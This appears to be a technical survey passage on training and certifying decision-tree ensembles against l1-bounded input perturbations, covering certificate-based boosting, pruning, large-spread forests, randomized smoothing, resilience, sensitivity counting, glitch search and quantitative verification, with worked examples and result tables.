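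## Training trees for l1 certificates

A learning algorithm that minimises only training error may put a threshold very close to many training examples. Tiny changes then move those examples across the threshold, so the model can be very accurate and still have almost no certificates. Robust training is designed to avoid such thresholds. The most direct method is to include the verifier's calculation in the training objective.

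### A certificate as a training objective

Boosting chooses each new tree to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the ensemble fits the training labels. The two labels are y = 1 and y = −1, and F(x) is the ensemble's total. The product y·F(x), called the margin, is positive when the ensemble labels the example correctly. A common loss is exp(−y·F(x)), which is close to 0 for a large positive margin and grows quickly as the margin becomes more negative.

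Robust training uses the worst margin that an attacker can reach within the budget:

```
worst-case loss = max of exp(−y·F(x + δ)) over all δ of size at most ε
                = exp(−m),  where m is the smallest y·F(x + δ)
```

The second line follows because the loss falls as the margin rises. A verifier for ensembles computes m, or a lower bound on it, and certifies a correctly labelled example if the result is positive. If training uses a lower bound, the training loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss still guarantees a low worst-case loss.

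Suppose an algorithm has ten training examples and must choose between two stumps, each with leaf values 1 and −1. The stump on x1 labels all ten correctly, but a change within the budget can move four of them across its threshold. The stump on x2 labels nine correctly, and all nine are too far from its threshold to cross it within the budget. A margin of 1 gives a loss of about 0.37, and a margin of −1 gives about 2.72.

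| Stump | Clean errors | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| on x1 | 0 of 10 | 3.68 | 13.08 |
| on x2 | 1 of 10 | 6.03 | 6.03 |

Ordinary training picks x1 and robust training picks x2, accepting one clean error in return for nine certificates.

Andriushchenko and Hein trained ensembles this way under l∞ in 2019. Their method relies on the features being independent, so it doesn't work for l1. Wang and colleagues developed the first training method of this kind for l1 and other lp norms.

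### Placing a stump when features share a budget

Under l1, the harm a new stump can do depends on how much of the budget an attacker needs for the earlier stumps. Suppose an example has label 1, its current total is 1.5, and the budget is 0.3. One earlier stump lowers the total by 1 if its feature moves by 0.2. The new stump tests another feature, adding 0.8 on the example's side of the threshold and subtracting 0.8 on the other side.

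| Distance to the new threshold | Smallest margin without crossing it | Budget left after crossing | Smallest margin after crossing | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.25 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the first row, an attacker has enough budget to cross the new threshold and flip the earlier stump. In the second row, the budget allows only one of these changes, and the example keeps its label. An l∞ budget of 0.3 would allow both changes in either row, so the two thresholds would be equivalent for this example in l∞ training.

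Wang and colleagues use their dynamic program for stumps to compute the worst margin during training. For each example, they fill in the table for all features except the one that the new stump would test. They then compute the smallest margin with the example on each side of the new threshold and take the smaller of the two. Leaving out a feature that no earlier stump uses doesn't change the table, so 20 stumps need at most 21 different tables per example, even on images with 784 pixels.

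For a fixed feature and threshold, the summed loss is convex in the two leaf values, so any local minimum is also the global one. The algorithm alternates between a shift that both leaves share and the difference between them. It finds the difference by repeatedly halving an interval, and the shift by a formula:

w = ½ · ln(P / N)

Here P is the total worst-case loss of the examples with label 1 before the shift, and N is that of the examples with label −1. If P is 8 and N is 2, the shift is about 0.69. This halves P and doubles N, so both become 4 and the total falls from 10 to 8. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every candidate feature and threshold and keeps the stump with the lowest loss. (Such greedy training may miss the best model. Vos and Verwer searched for optimal robust trees under l∞ in 2022.)

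### The budget left on the way down a tree

Ordinary training sends each example to one child of every node it reaches. Robust training also sends it to the other child if its remaining budget is enough to cross the threshold. For l1, the remaining budget at a node is ε minus the sum of the distances to the thresholds that the example had to cross to get there.

Suppose an example has input (0.3, 0.2) and a budget of 0.4, and the root test is x1 ≤ 0.5. The example enters the true side with the full 0.4 and the false side with 0.2, since crossing the root threshold uses 0.2. On the false side, it can then cross an x2 threshold at 0.3, which is 0.1 away, but not one at 0.45, which is 0.25 away. Under l∞, it would still have 0.4 on both sides and could cross either x2 threshold.

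The one-test-per-feature rule keeps this subtraction correct. Wang and colleagues justify the rule by noting that trees usually have fewer levels than the data have features. However, it prevents any single path from selecting a middle range of a feature, such as incomes between 20,000 and 40,000.

When the algorithm adds a tree to an ensemble, it also needs the worst total that the earlier trees can give. Computing this exactly at every step would take too long, so the algorithm finds the worst output of each earlier tree separately and adds them up, which is the multi-level method without merging. The sum is quick to update, but each tree's worst output is computed as if the whole remaining budget were available to that tree. For the three-tree ensemble at a budget of 0.45, the sum is 3, although the highest reachable total is −1. Training with this bound would treat the input as vulnerable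 even though it has a certificate.

### Raising the budget in steps

Greedy training can fail to learn anything if it starts with the full budget. Suppose the features are pixels between 0 and 1 and the l1 budget is 1. An attacker can then change any one pixel to any value, so every example can reach both leaves of the first stump, whatever its threshold. Two equal leaves give the lowest worst-case loss, so the stump has no effect on the model's predictions. The same then happens with every later stump. A model can be robust at this budget only if an attacker has to cross several thresholds on different features, and a greedy algorithm never builds such a model because it adds one stump at a time.

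Wang and colleagues therefore start with a small budget and raise it with each new stump, or with each new level of a tree. They put the reason more mildly, saying that with a large starting budget, the first few stumps allow too much change and the later ones too little. For a final budget of 1, spreading the increase over two to four rounds worked best.

### Clean and verified error

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary, l∞ and l1 training on five data sets. They computed the l1 verified error with a MILP, which is complete, so the figures are exact robust test errors. Each cell in the last two columns lists the errors after ordinary, l∞ and l1 training.

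| Stump ensembles | Stumps | l1 budget | l∞ training budget | Clean error (ordinary / l∞ / l1) | l1 verified error (ordinary / l∞ / l1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73% / 4.37% / 1.46% | 95.62% / 99.27% / 35.77% |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 21.43% / 29.2% / 27.27% | 37.66% / 35.06% / 31.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.60% / 7.50% / 7.10% | 69.85% / 10.45% / 10.35% |
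| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.05% / 9.25% / 12.40% | 87.5% / 57.05% / 32.20% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.23% / 1.68% / 1.28% | 58.76% / 3.30% / 2.81% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.59% / 1.33% / 4.49% | 66.01% / 17.46% / 16.23% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.17% / 4.52% / 3.71% | 92.46% / 9.64% / 8.24% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.81% / 3.91% / 7.73% | 99.49% / 44.22% / 33.46% |

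In four rows, the two budgets are equal. The l∞ ball then contains the l1 ball, so l∞ training protects against every l1 change within the budget, and also against many larger changes that don't matter here. Dropping this extra protection lowered the clean error on all four data sets, by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and slightly lowered the verified error too.

In the other four rows, the l1 budget is larger and neither ball contains the other. On three of these data sets, l1 training reduced the verified error much more than l∞ training did, but it usually gave a higher clean error. The exception was breast-cancer, where l1 training did better on both measures. The tradeoff was poor on MNIST 1 vs. 5, where l1 training raised the clean error by 3.2 points compared with l∞ training and lowered the verified error by only 1.2.

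The results for ensembles of five trees, each of depth 5, show a larger cost.

| Tree ensembles | l1 budget | l∞ training budget | Clean error (ordinary / l∞ / l1) | l1 verified error (ordinary / l∞ / l1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.65% / 7.85% / 18.71% | 99.85% / 89.54% / 65.18% |
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73% / 0.73% / 9.56% | 99.26% / 99.63% / 47.05% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64% / 0.64% / 4.59% | 97.38% / 64.11% / 36.23% |
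| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.12% / 1.96% / 7.64% | 100.0% / 52.33% / 39.67% |

A classifier that gives every input the more common label has a verified error equal to the share of the rarer class, because no change to an input can alter its output. For the Fashion-MNIST shoes, which are evenly split between the two classes, this constant classifier's error is 50%, and the l1-trained trees do worse, at 65.18%. About 35% of the breast-cancer records are malignant, so although l1 training cuts the stumps' verified error from 99.27% to 35.77%, they only match the constant classifier, and the trees again do worse. These models are still far more useful than a constant classifier because they label most unmodified inputs correctly. The digit models clearly beat the constant classifier, whose verified error would be about 44% for 1 vs. 5 and 48% for 2 vs. 6.

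Stumps also did better than trees wherever the data and the l1 budget were the same, so *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) leaves the tree method out of its detailed comparisons. The loose bound for earlier trees is a likely cause, since it overestimates what an attacker can do. To save time, l1 training for trees also used only 5,000 images per task, which may account for part of the trees' higher clean error.

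### Why the clean error rises

Sometimes two groups of inputs from different classes are too close together for any classifier to be certifiably correct on both. Suppose 60% of inputs have a feature value of 0.2 and class 0, and the other 40% have a value of 0.5 and class 1. With a budget of 0.2, a feature change can move inputs from either group to 0.35, where the model can give only one label. At most 60% of the inputs can therefore have a correct, certified label.

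This limit doesn't require a higher clean error. A threshold at 0.45 labels every input correctly and certifies the first group, which is 0.25 away. Its clean error is 0% and its verified error is 40%. A model that always predicts class 0 has the same verified error, but a clean error of 40%.

The worst-case loss is the same for these two models if they give the same score for class 0. It depends only on the worst output that each example can reach, and the second group can reach the class 0 leaf in either model. Once training can't protect an example, labeling the unmodified example correctly doesn't lower the loss. A developer could reward correct labels by adding some of the ordinary loss to the objective, but might lose a few certificates.

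### Robustness in one norm and not in another

A model's l∞ verified error may be a poor guide to its l1 verified error. After l∞ training, the breast-cancer stumps had a verified error of 10.94% at an l∞ budget of 0.3, but 99.27% at an l1 budget of 1. The l1 error was slightly worse than after ordinary training. An l1 attacker can use the entire budget on one feature and move it more than three times as far as the l∞ budget allows.

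The l1-trained models lost less when the norm changed. Wang and colleagues also measured their l∞ verified error at the l∞ training budgets:

| Stump ensembles | l1 training budget | l∞ test budget | Ordinary training | l∞ training | l1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 88.32% | 10.94% | 17.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 98.85% | 19.30% | 27.60% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 66.20% | 3.60% | 11.59% |
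| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100.0% | 8.69% | 15.28% |

The l1 certificates don't explain this, since on images they guarantee almost nothing under l∞. The l1-trained models evidently also have thresholds away from the data, but only the direct l∞ measurement shows this.

Kantchelian and colleagues found a sharper conflict between norms when they hardened the boosted trees in their digit experiment. Their method, adversarial boosting, uses an attack instead of the verifier. In each boosting round, the fast coordinate search altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to shrink the margin as much as it could. The next tree then trained on the original and altered images together, all with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images, though never more than 24,000 at once. They chose 28 pixels, the width of the image, because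 changing so few can't make a handwritten 2 look like a 6. They also had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate.

An attack finds a bad margin but not always the worst one, so this training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In the digit experiment, hardening made the model more resistant to l0 changes but easier to fool under l1, l2 and l∞. A plausible explanation is that l0 counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. Crossing a threshold 0.01 away then adds as much to the l0 distance as crossing one 0.5 away, so training doesn't favor the more distant threshold. The resulting model may force an attacker to change many pixels, but each only by a tiny amount.

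The hardened model was also harder to certify, and the MILP solver was still running on it after a day. Training against an attack doesn't ensure that a model stays practical to verify, whereas training on a certificate rewards only the robustness that the verifier can prove.

### Removing training examples

Yang and colleagues change the training data rather than the learning algorithm. Two examples with different labels can't both have a robustness radius above r if they are less than 2r apart, because the point halfway between them is within r of both. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes as few examples as possible so that all remaining pairs with different labels are at least 2r apart. Any learning algorithm can then train on the remaining examples.

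To find the examples to remove, the program builds a graph with one point per example and a line between any two that are too close and have different labels. It then looks for the smallest set of points that touches every line. With two labels, a standard matching algorithm finds this set quickly. With three or more labels, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

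In the theory behind pruning, Yang and colleagues show that a classifier with the lowest possible robust error can be built from one set of inputs per label. The sets must lie at least 2r apart and should together contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. Pruning solves the same problem on the training data instead of the full distribution.

The experiments used l∞ with r = 0.3. On single trees, where the exact search measures the radius, pruning multiplied the average radius by 1.19 to 4.51 across the nine data sets. Robust splitting, a rival method that chooses the tree's tests more cautiously, multiplied it by 1.09 to 5.86. Pruning did better on six data sets and robust splitting on three. Retraining on attacked examples was less reliable and reduced the average radius on three data sets.

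These factors are averages over correctly classified inputs, so they don't measure the loss in accuracy, which can be larger than necessary. In the example with groups at 0.2 and 0.5, pruning would remove the smaller group, and a tree trained on the rest would label everything class 0. The threshold at 0.45 has the same verified error and no clean errors, but the pruned data no longer contain the examples a learning algorithm would need to find it.

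Pruning works with any distance, but it suits ordinary trees less well under l1. If two examples are 0.6 apart under l∞, at least one feature differs by 0.6, and a test halfway between its two values leaves 0.3 on either side. Under l1, the same distance may be spread over many features. The inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.6 apart in l1, but any single-feature test between them is within 0.15 of at least one of them. An oblique split at x1 + x2 ≤ 0.7 is 0.3 from both. An ordinary tree can only approximate this slanted border with a staircase of many tests.

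The l1 distance works better than l∞ for yes-or-no features because it counts how many features differ. Under l∞, any two different records of such features are exactly 1 apart, so the distance doesn't show which records are similar, and the features had to be transformed first.

### Keeping thresholds apart

In the large-spread ensembles of Calzavara and colleagues, the 2ε gap between different trees' thresholds prevents attacks on those trees from conflicting. An example of a conflict is when one tree flips its vote if x1 falls to 0.4 and another flips if x1 rises above 0.5. No value of x1 flips both trees, even though an input with x1 = 0.45 is 0.05 away from each flip and adding the distances suggests that a budget of 0.1 is enough for both.

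With the gap in place, the sizes of attacks on different trees combine by a simple rule in every norm. For example, an ensemble built for ε = 0.1 might have five trees with one vote each and radii of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.3. For simplicity, these radii are the same in every norm, as they are if reaching each nearest leaf requires changing only one feature. An attacker needs to flip three votes and picks the first three trees.

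| Norm | How the three sizes combine | Total | Certificate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum | 0.13 | yes |
| l2 | root of the sum of squares | 0.081 | no |
| l∞ | largest | 0.06 | no |

Sorting the radii is therefore enough in every norm, and the check takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total. This doesn't work for boosted trees under l1, because their scores differ.

Ordinary forests are far from meeting the condition. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues examined, any two trees already violated it, because the trees kept reusing the same important features and often the same thresholds. Picking a conflict-free subset of a given size is NP-hard as well. Their training algorithm therefore repairs the trees as it selects them:

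1. Train an ordinary random forest with several times as many trees as needed, and start the new ensemble with one of them at random.
2. Take the tree with the fewest conflicting features as the next candidate.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, lower the smaller one and raise the larger one by a random amount. Repeat until no conflict remains.
4. If this takes too many rounds, discard the candidate. Continue from step 2 until the ensemble is large enough.

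For large ensembles, the algorithm can first divide the features into groups and build a smaller ensemble on each. Trees from different groups share no features, so they can't conflict, but each tree has less information.

The table shows results for 101 trees of depth up to 6 at the largest budgets tested. A range means that SILVA, the verifier used for ordinary forests, left some inputs undecided for that forest.

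| Data set | ε | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, large-spread | l∞ robust error, ordinary | l∞ robust error, large-spread | l1 robust error, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST T-shirts vs. dresses | 0.015 | 4% | 8% | 48–50% | 11% | 9% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.015 | 1% | 1% | 28–38% | 6% | 3% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 2% | 12% | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 6% | 15% | 19% | 18% | 17% |

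On the digits, the restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy and greatly improved l∞ robustness. On Webspam, clean error rose by nine points and robust error fell by one, so the main benefit was easier verification. On the malware data, going from 25 shallow trees to 101 deeper ones reduced the ordinary forest's error from 12% to 2%, but the large-spread ensemble's error stayed at about 12%. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread ensemble relied less on some informative numerical features and more on categories and ranks. Small changes in any norm can't move categories or ranks across a threshold, which explains why the l1 and l∞ errors are the same.

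The ordinary forests have no l1 figures because SILVA is exact only for l∞, so the l1 column doesn't show whether the restriction improved l1 robustness. The budgets are also very small for l1. Zhang and colleagues measured an average l1 radius of 0.568 on ordinary boosted trees for the same two digits, almost 40 times the budget of 0.015.

This design would be difficult to extend to larger budgets. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it at ε = 0.015, and only two can at ε = 0.3. Only one tree can test it when ε is 0.5 or more, which includes the l1 budget of 1 that Wang and colleagues used for stumps.

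The new verifier, CARVE, processed the whole digit test set in 129 seconds, while SILVA, running on the ordinary forest, left 166 inputs undecided after ten minutes on each. Both results are for l∞ changes, but CARVE's running time doesn't depend on the norm.

In their 2024 work on boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues enforce the condition during training. They modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold for the same feature within 2ε of it. Fewer thresholds remain available after each tree, so training may have to stop early. They report that the resulting models are still accurate enough for practical use.

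### Adding noise to a stump ensemble

Randomised smoothing certifies a smoothed version of the model, which returns the label that the original model gives most often when random noise is added to the input. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* applies this to stumps. It allows any continuous noise that favours no direction, so it can use existing guarantees for many lp norms.

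A simple case shows how noise leads to an l1 certificate. Add to every feature an independent random number, spread evenly between −λ and λ. The noisy inputs fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the cube moves with it, and the old and new cubes share at least the fraction

1 − (|δ1| + … + |δd|) / 2λ

of their volume. A change of l1 size s can therefore lower the probability of any label by at most s/2λ. If the leading label has probability p and there are two classes, it stays ahead for every l1 change smaller than 2λ·(p − ½).

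In an example with three stumps on separate features, each stump votes −1 and flips its vote when its feature moves by 0.2. With λ = 0.4, each stump keeps its vote with probability 0.75. At least two keep their votes with probability 0.844, which gives a certificate for every l1 change below 0.275.

For most models, p has to be estimated from many random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. With stumps, a program can calculate p exactly, because the noise is independent across features and each feature can contribute only a few different scores, whose probabilities follow from the distances to its thresholds. The program combines the features one at a time in a table that holds the probability of every possible total. This is practical if the scores are multiples of a fixed step, since otherwise the number of different totals may grow too large. In ensembles of deeper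 trees, a single tree's output can depend on several features, and trees that share features depend on the same noise, so their probabilities can't simply be combined this way.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model. Suppose a stump ensemble with one feature predicts class 1 between 0.28 and 0.32 and class 0 everywhere else. At 0.3 it predicts class 1, and a change of just over 0.02 flips the label. With λ = 0.4, only 5% of the noisy inputs fall between 0.28 and 0.32, so the smoothed model predicts class 0 at the same input, with a certificate for every change below 0.36. If a bank certified the smoothed model but kept using the original one, its 0.36 guarantee would be for the opposite of the decision it actually made.

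## What certificates at test inputs leave unproved about the whole model

The example tree from the first section has a certificate at (0.3, 0.2) for an l1 budget of 0.25. The input (0.45, 0.28) gets the same label, but raising x1 by 0.05 and x2 by 0.02 takes it to the edge of leaf D, so its radius is only 0.07. An evaluator who tested only the first input would not learn that the second was so close to a label change.

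A certificate carries over to nearby inputs, but its radius shrinks with distance. If an input has a certificate at ε, every input at l1 distance s < ε from it has the same label and a certificate at ε − s, because a change of at most ε − s from that second input stays inside the original ball. The two inputs here are 0.23 apart, so the certificate at 0.25 guarantees a radius of only 0.02 at the second one.

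Verified error is measured on the checked inputs and only estimates the error on new inputs from the same source. If it is 15% on 1,000 test inputs, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate for that source probably lies between 13% and 17%. It may be useless for predicting the error on inputs from a different source.

### Resilience

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a three-test decision tree and an attacker with an l1 budget of 0.75. It compares two test sets of ten inputs each, which differ only by small shifts. The tree labels nine inputs correctly in each set, but it is robust on seven in the first and four in the second, because more inputs in the second set lie close to a threshold.

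They propose a stricter measure, resilience. A model is resilient at a test input if it labels the input correctly and no attack within the budget changes the label it gives to that input or to any input in a stated neighbourhood. The model doesn't have to label the neighbours correctly, since their correct labels are unknown. In the illustration, with a neighbourhood of 0.5 in every feature, both test sets have a resilience of 40%.

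Calzavara and colleagues write that ordinary verifiers can't readily prove resilience, because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs. For l1 budgets and neighbourhoods like theirs, a small change to the gap formula is enough. If each feature of a neighbour may differ by up to η from the test input, the neighbour closest to a leaf box has already covered up to η of every gap. The l1 distance from the whole neighbourhood to the box is then the sum of

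max(gap − η, 0)

over all features. If this sum exceeds the budget for every other-label leaf, the input is resilient, provided that the model also labels it correctly. At (0.3, 0.2) with η = 0.05, the gaps to leaf D fall from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.05, so the guaranteed budget falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The MILP for ensembles can make the same deduction from the cost of each feature's intervals.

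The method in the paper instead analyses the model once, without any test data, and finds a region in which no attack succeeds.

1. Start at the root with the set of all inputs, unaltered.
2. At each test, send every input to the child it belongs to. If the attacker can still afford it, also send the inputs near the threshold to the other child, and record where they came from and what the move cost.
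3. Compare the leaves. If some inputs reach one leaf unaltered and an other-label leaf after an attack, mark them as unstable.

Every input that the analysis leaves unmarked is stable. Suppose an attacker may change one feature of an input to the example tree by up to 0.1. Within leaf A, the analysis marks the inputs with x2 above 0.5, which can reach B, and those with x1 above 0.4 and x2 above 0.3, which can reach D.

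An l1 change of 0.08 can flip the label of the input (0.45, 0.28), but the input stays unmarked because the flip requires changing both features. The analysis can't express an l1 budget. It gives each feature a fixed range of possible changes, and any change to a feature, however small, uses a fixed amount of the attacker's budget. This covers l0 and l∞ attackers, but not one who can divide a budget freely. A cautious user can replace an l1 budget with an l∞ budget of the same size.

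For a forest, the algorithm collects the marked regions of all the trees and keeps splitting them, discarding any piece on which the majority vote can't change. It can stop at any time and still give a valid lower bound on resilience. Forests of 9 trees of depth 3 took seconds, and 17 trees took about 16 minutes. Early trials suggested that the method may not scale to MNIST.

The experiments used an attacker who changes one feature by between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the data. Calzavara and colleagues also drew 100 random neighbours of each test input to get an upper bound on resilience, since one vulnerable neighbour rules resilience out. The table covers normally trained models. The neighbourhood column shows how far each feature of a neighbour may differ from the test input, and a range in the last column means the two bounds differ.

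| Data set | Model | Neighbourhood | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | one tree, depth 5 | 0.01 | 72.1% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Diabetes | 7 trees, depth 3 | 0.01 | 71.4% | 64.9% | 62.3–63.6% |
| Cod-RNA | one tree, depth 5 | 0.01 | 87.4% | 43.3% | 33.0–33.4% |
| Cod-RNA | 7 trees, depth 3 | 0.01 | 77.5% | 68.6% | 61.2–64.0% |
| Breast cancer | one tree, depth 5 | 0.05 | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
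| Breast cancer | 7 trees, depth 3 | 0.05 | 94.8% | 92.6% | 88.1–92.6% |
| Sensorless | one tree, depth 5 | 0.03 | 100% | 93.3% | 39.9–40.1% |
| Sensorless | 7 trees, depth 3 | 0.03 | 100% | 98.5% | 91.2–93.5% |

Most differences are a few percentage points, but the single tree for the sensorless data (measurements from electric motors) drops from 93% to 40%. The attacker there can change a feature by 0.20, and the neighbourhood adds only 0.03, so more than half of the test inputs must lie just outside the attacker's reach. Measuring verified error at several budgets would probably have shown the same sudden drop.

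Stricter measures such as resilience don't remove ordinary sampling error. When the researchers replaced every diabetes test input with a random neighbour within 0.04, the robustness of the seven-tree forest varied between 63.0% and 70.1% over 100 such test sets. This range is less alarming than it looks because the test set has only about 154 people, which already gives a standard error of almost 4 points. A larger test set would reduce that error.

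### Why robustness at every input is impossible

A tree that assigns two different labels cannot be robust at every possible input if its features vary continuously, so requiring robustness everywhere is not a workable way to avoid depending on test data. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between two inputs with different labels, and there are inputs on either side of that point that are arbitrarily close together. Some inputs therefore fail however small the budget is. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that admits everyone above a certain grade, where two applicants with almost equal grades can get different decisions even though nothing is wrong with the model.

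(Yes-or-no features are an exception, but only because an l1 budget below 1 allows no valid change to them.)

One solution is to let the model decline to answer. Calzavara and colleagues note that any classifier becomes robust at every input it labels if it returns "no reliable prediction" outside the proven stable region. For a single tree and an l1 budget, the software can run the one-pass verifier on each new input and withhold the label if there is no certificate, without computing the region in advance. Two inputs within the budget of each other then never receive opposite labels.

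How often the model declines depends on where the inputs fall. If both features of the example tree run from 0 to 1 and the l1 budget is 0.1, the inputs without a certificate fill 25% of the square. The borders between the classes have a total length of 1.3, so a strip 0.1 wide on each side would have an area of 0.26, but the two corners make the actual area 0.01 smaller.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

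A bank may want to know whether a few features, such as age or sex, can ever decide an application on their own. A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs exist that agree on all other features but get clearly different outputs. Neither input is given in advance, so checking for sensitivity means searching the whole input space.

Naik and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Ahmad and colleagues proved this problem NP-hard for tree ensembles and solved it with a pseudo-Boolean encoding, which uses linear constraints on 0-1 variables. The resulting tool could find sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles. Naik and colleagues describe the permitted change in the chosen features as potentially small, while Chandra and colleagues describe it as arbitrary.

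If the program had variables for the feature values, such a search could include a limit on the l1 size of the change as a linear constraint. But the limit would restrict the search very little, because both inputs can lie right next to a threshold, and even a tiny budget is then enough to cross one threshold in every chosen feature. The required difference in output does more to make the question meaningful, since it excludes pairs whose scores barely differ.

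A single sensitive pair also provides little evidence of how common sensitivity is. An ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into cells of constant output, and Naik and colleagues count the sensitive ones. A cell is sensitive if changing only the chosen features can lead to another cell whose output differs by more than a stated amount.

The example tree has one threshold for x1 and two for x2, which gives six cells. Changing x1 alone matters only if x2 is between 0.3 and 0.6, where it moves the input between leaves A and D. Two of the six cells are therefore sensitive to x1.

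The tool XCount represents the trees as decision diagrams, which are graphs that store repeated pieces only once. It splits the problem into parts by fixing the chosen features to particular intervals, solves each part separately, and uses random sampling to avoid counting a cell twice when it appears in several parts. The tests used settings that guaranteed a count within 10% of the true one with a probability of at least 90%.

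XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, and the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. The problems came from ten data sets and used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, with a time limit of 30 minutes. Size was still a serious obstacle, since XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. On census data, models trained with a stronger penalty on complexity had fewer sensitive cells at about the same accuracy.

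The count can't express an l1 budget, because it measures distance by the number of thresholds crossed. A move of 0.01 may cross ten closely spaced thresholds, while a move of 0.5 may cross none. The result can't be converted to an l1 budget either, because part of a cell may lie within the budget of another cell while the rest does not. The count also gives a narrow cell the same weight as one that covers half of the input space.

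### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues look for glitches, which a sensible cut-off doesn't produce. A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in one feature, where the output falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, as that feature increases. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. In the breast-cancer model from the first section, the estimate went from 80% to 29% and back up to 71% as the cell-shape feature rose from 0.0507 to 0.0539.

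The example tree has no glitches, because raising either feature can change its label only from class 0 to class 1. Some inputs at its thresholds still have a radius of 0. A model with two classes can therefore be free of glitches even though it can't be robust everywhere.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The search for a glitch uses the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues with three copies of the test variables, one for each input. Further constraints make the three inputs agree on every feature but one and give the middle input a different label from the outer two.

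The researchers ran the glitch search on 15 models with between 4 and 1,000 trees. Finding the largest glitch took 0.013 seconds for a model with four trees and 74 minutes for one with 500. Five searches reached the 5,000-second limit, but the solver still returned the best glitch it had found. In an ordinary webspam model with 100 trees, 98 of the 99 features had a glitch of magnitude above 0.001.

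Glitches were much rarer than failures of robustness near test inputs. Using Chen and colleagues' l∞ verifier, the researchers searched around sampled test inputs for an ordinary ijcnn1 model and found 396 cases where a change of at most 0.004 altered the label. In 133 of these cases, training examples with both labels were equally close, so a label change was expected. The same search found only 31 glitches.

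Only one feature changes in a glitch, so the l1, l2 and l∞ sizes of the move all equal the size of the change in that feature. If the middle input has an l1 certificate at ε, both outer inputs must be more than ε away, which rules out any label-changing glitch around it of width 2ε or less. The definition of a glitch doesn't cover outputs that oscillate when several features change together, which the paper leaves for later work.

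### How much of the input space fails

Quantitative verification measures the share of the input space that violates a property. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) applies it to robustness and to fairness, which it defines as keeping the same label when a protected feature such as age changes. Inputs at a border between classes add to the violating share instead of causing the whole test to fail.

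They also allow a confidence threshold, and require robustness only at inputs the model labels with confidence above it. In a boosted ensemble, the confidence comes from the total score. For the three-tree ensemble, the usual formula converts totals of −5, −3 and −1 to confidences of about 99%, 95% and 73% in class 0.

With a threshold of 96%, only inputs with a total of −5 count, which are those with x1 up to 0.7 and x2 up to 0.3. Class 1 requires x1 above 0.7 and x2 above 0.3, so most of these inputs are well away from it, but the two regions meet at the corner (0.7, 0.3). At an l1 budget of 0.1, the inputs in a small triangle at that corner fail. They make up about 2.4% of the confident inputs if both features run from 0 to 1. Without the threshold, 19.5% of all inputs would fail.

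With a confidence threshold, a model can be robust at every remaining input, but only if a wide enough band of low confidence separates its confident regions. A single tree whose leaves all have the same confidence has no such band, so a threshold either changes nothing or excludes every input.

The method, BoxQTE, works with pairs of leaf combinations that have different labels. It enlarges one combination's box by the permitted change in each feature. Every input in the other box that falls inside the enlarged box violates the property. A logic solver finds the overlapping pairs, so BoxQTE doesn't have to check every pair. As BoxQTE runs, it maintains lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs that satisfy the property.

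Zhao and colleagues tested the method on boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, using five data sets about people. They allowed each numerical feature to change by up to 10% of its range. The robustness runs gave exact answers in 40 to 541 seconds without a confidence threshold and in 18 to 501 seconds with a threshold of 70%. They also adapted a more general method from neural networks, but none of its three versions finished any of the runs that had no threshold within ten minutes.

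In the fairness tests, only the protected feature could change. Changing age would alter the label in 8.2% of the input space for a bank-marketing model, but in only 0.4% for a census-income model. As with other exact methods, the running time grows steeply with the size of the ensemble.

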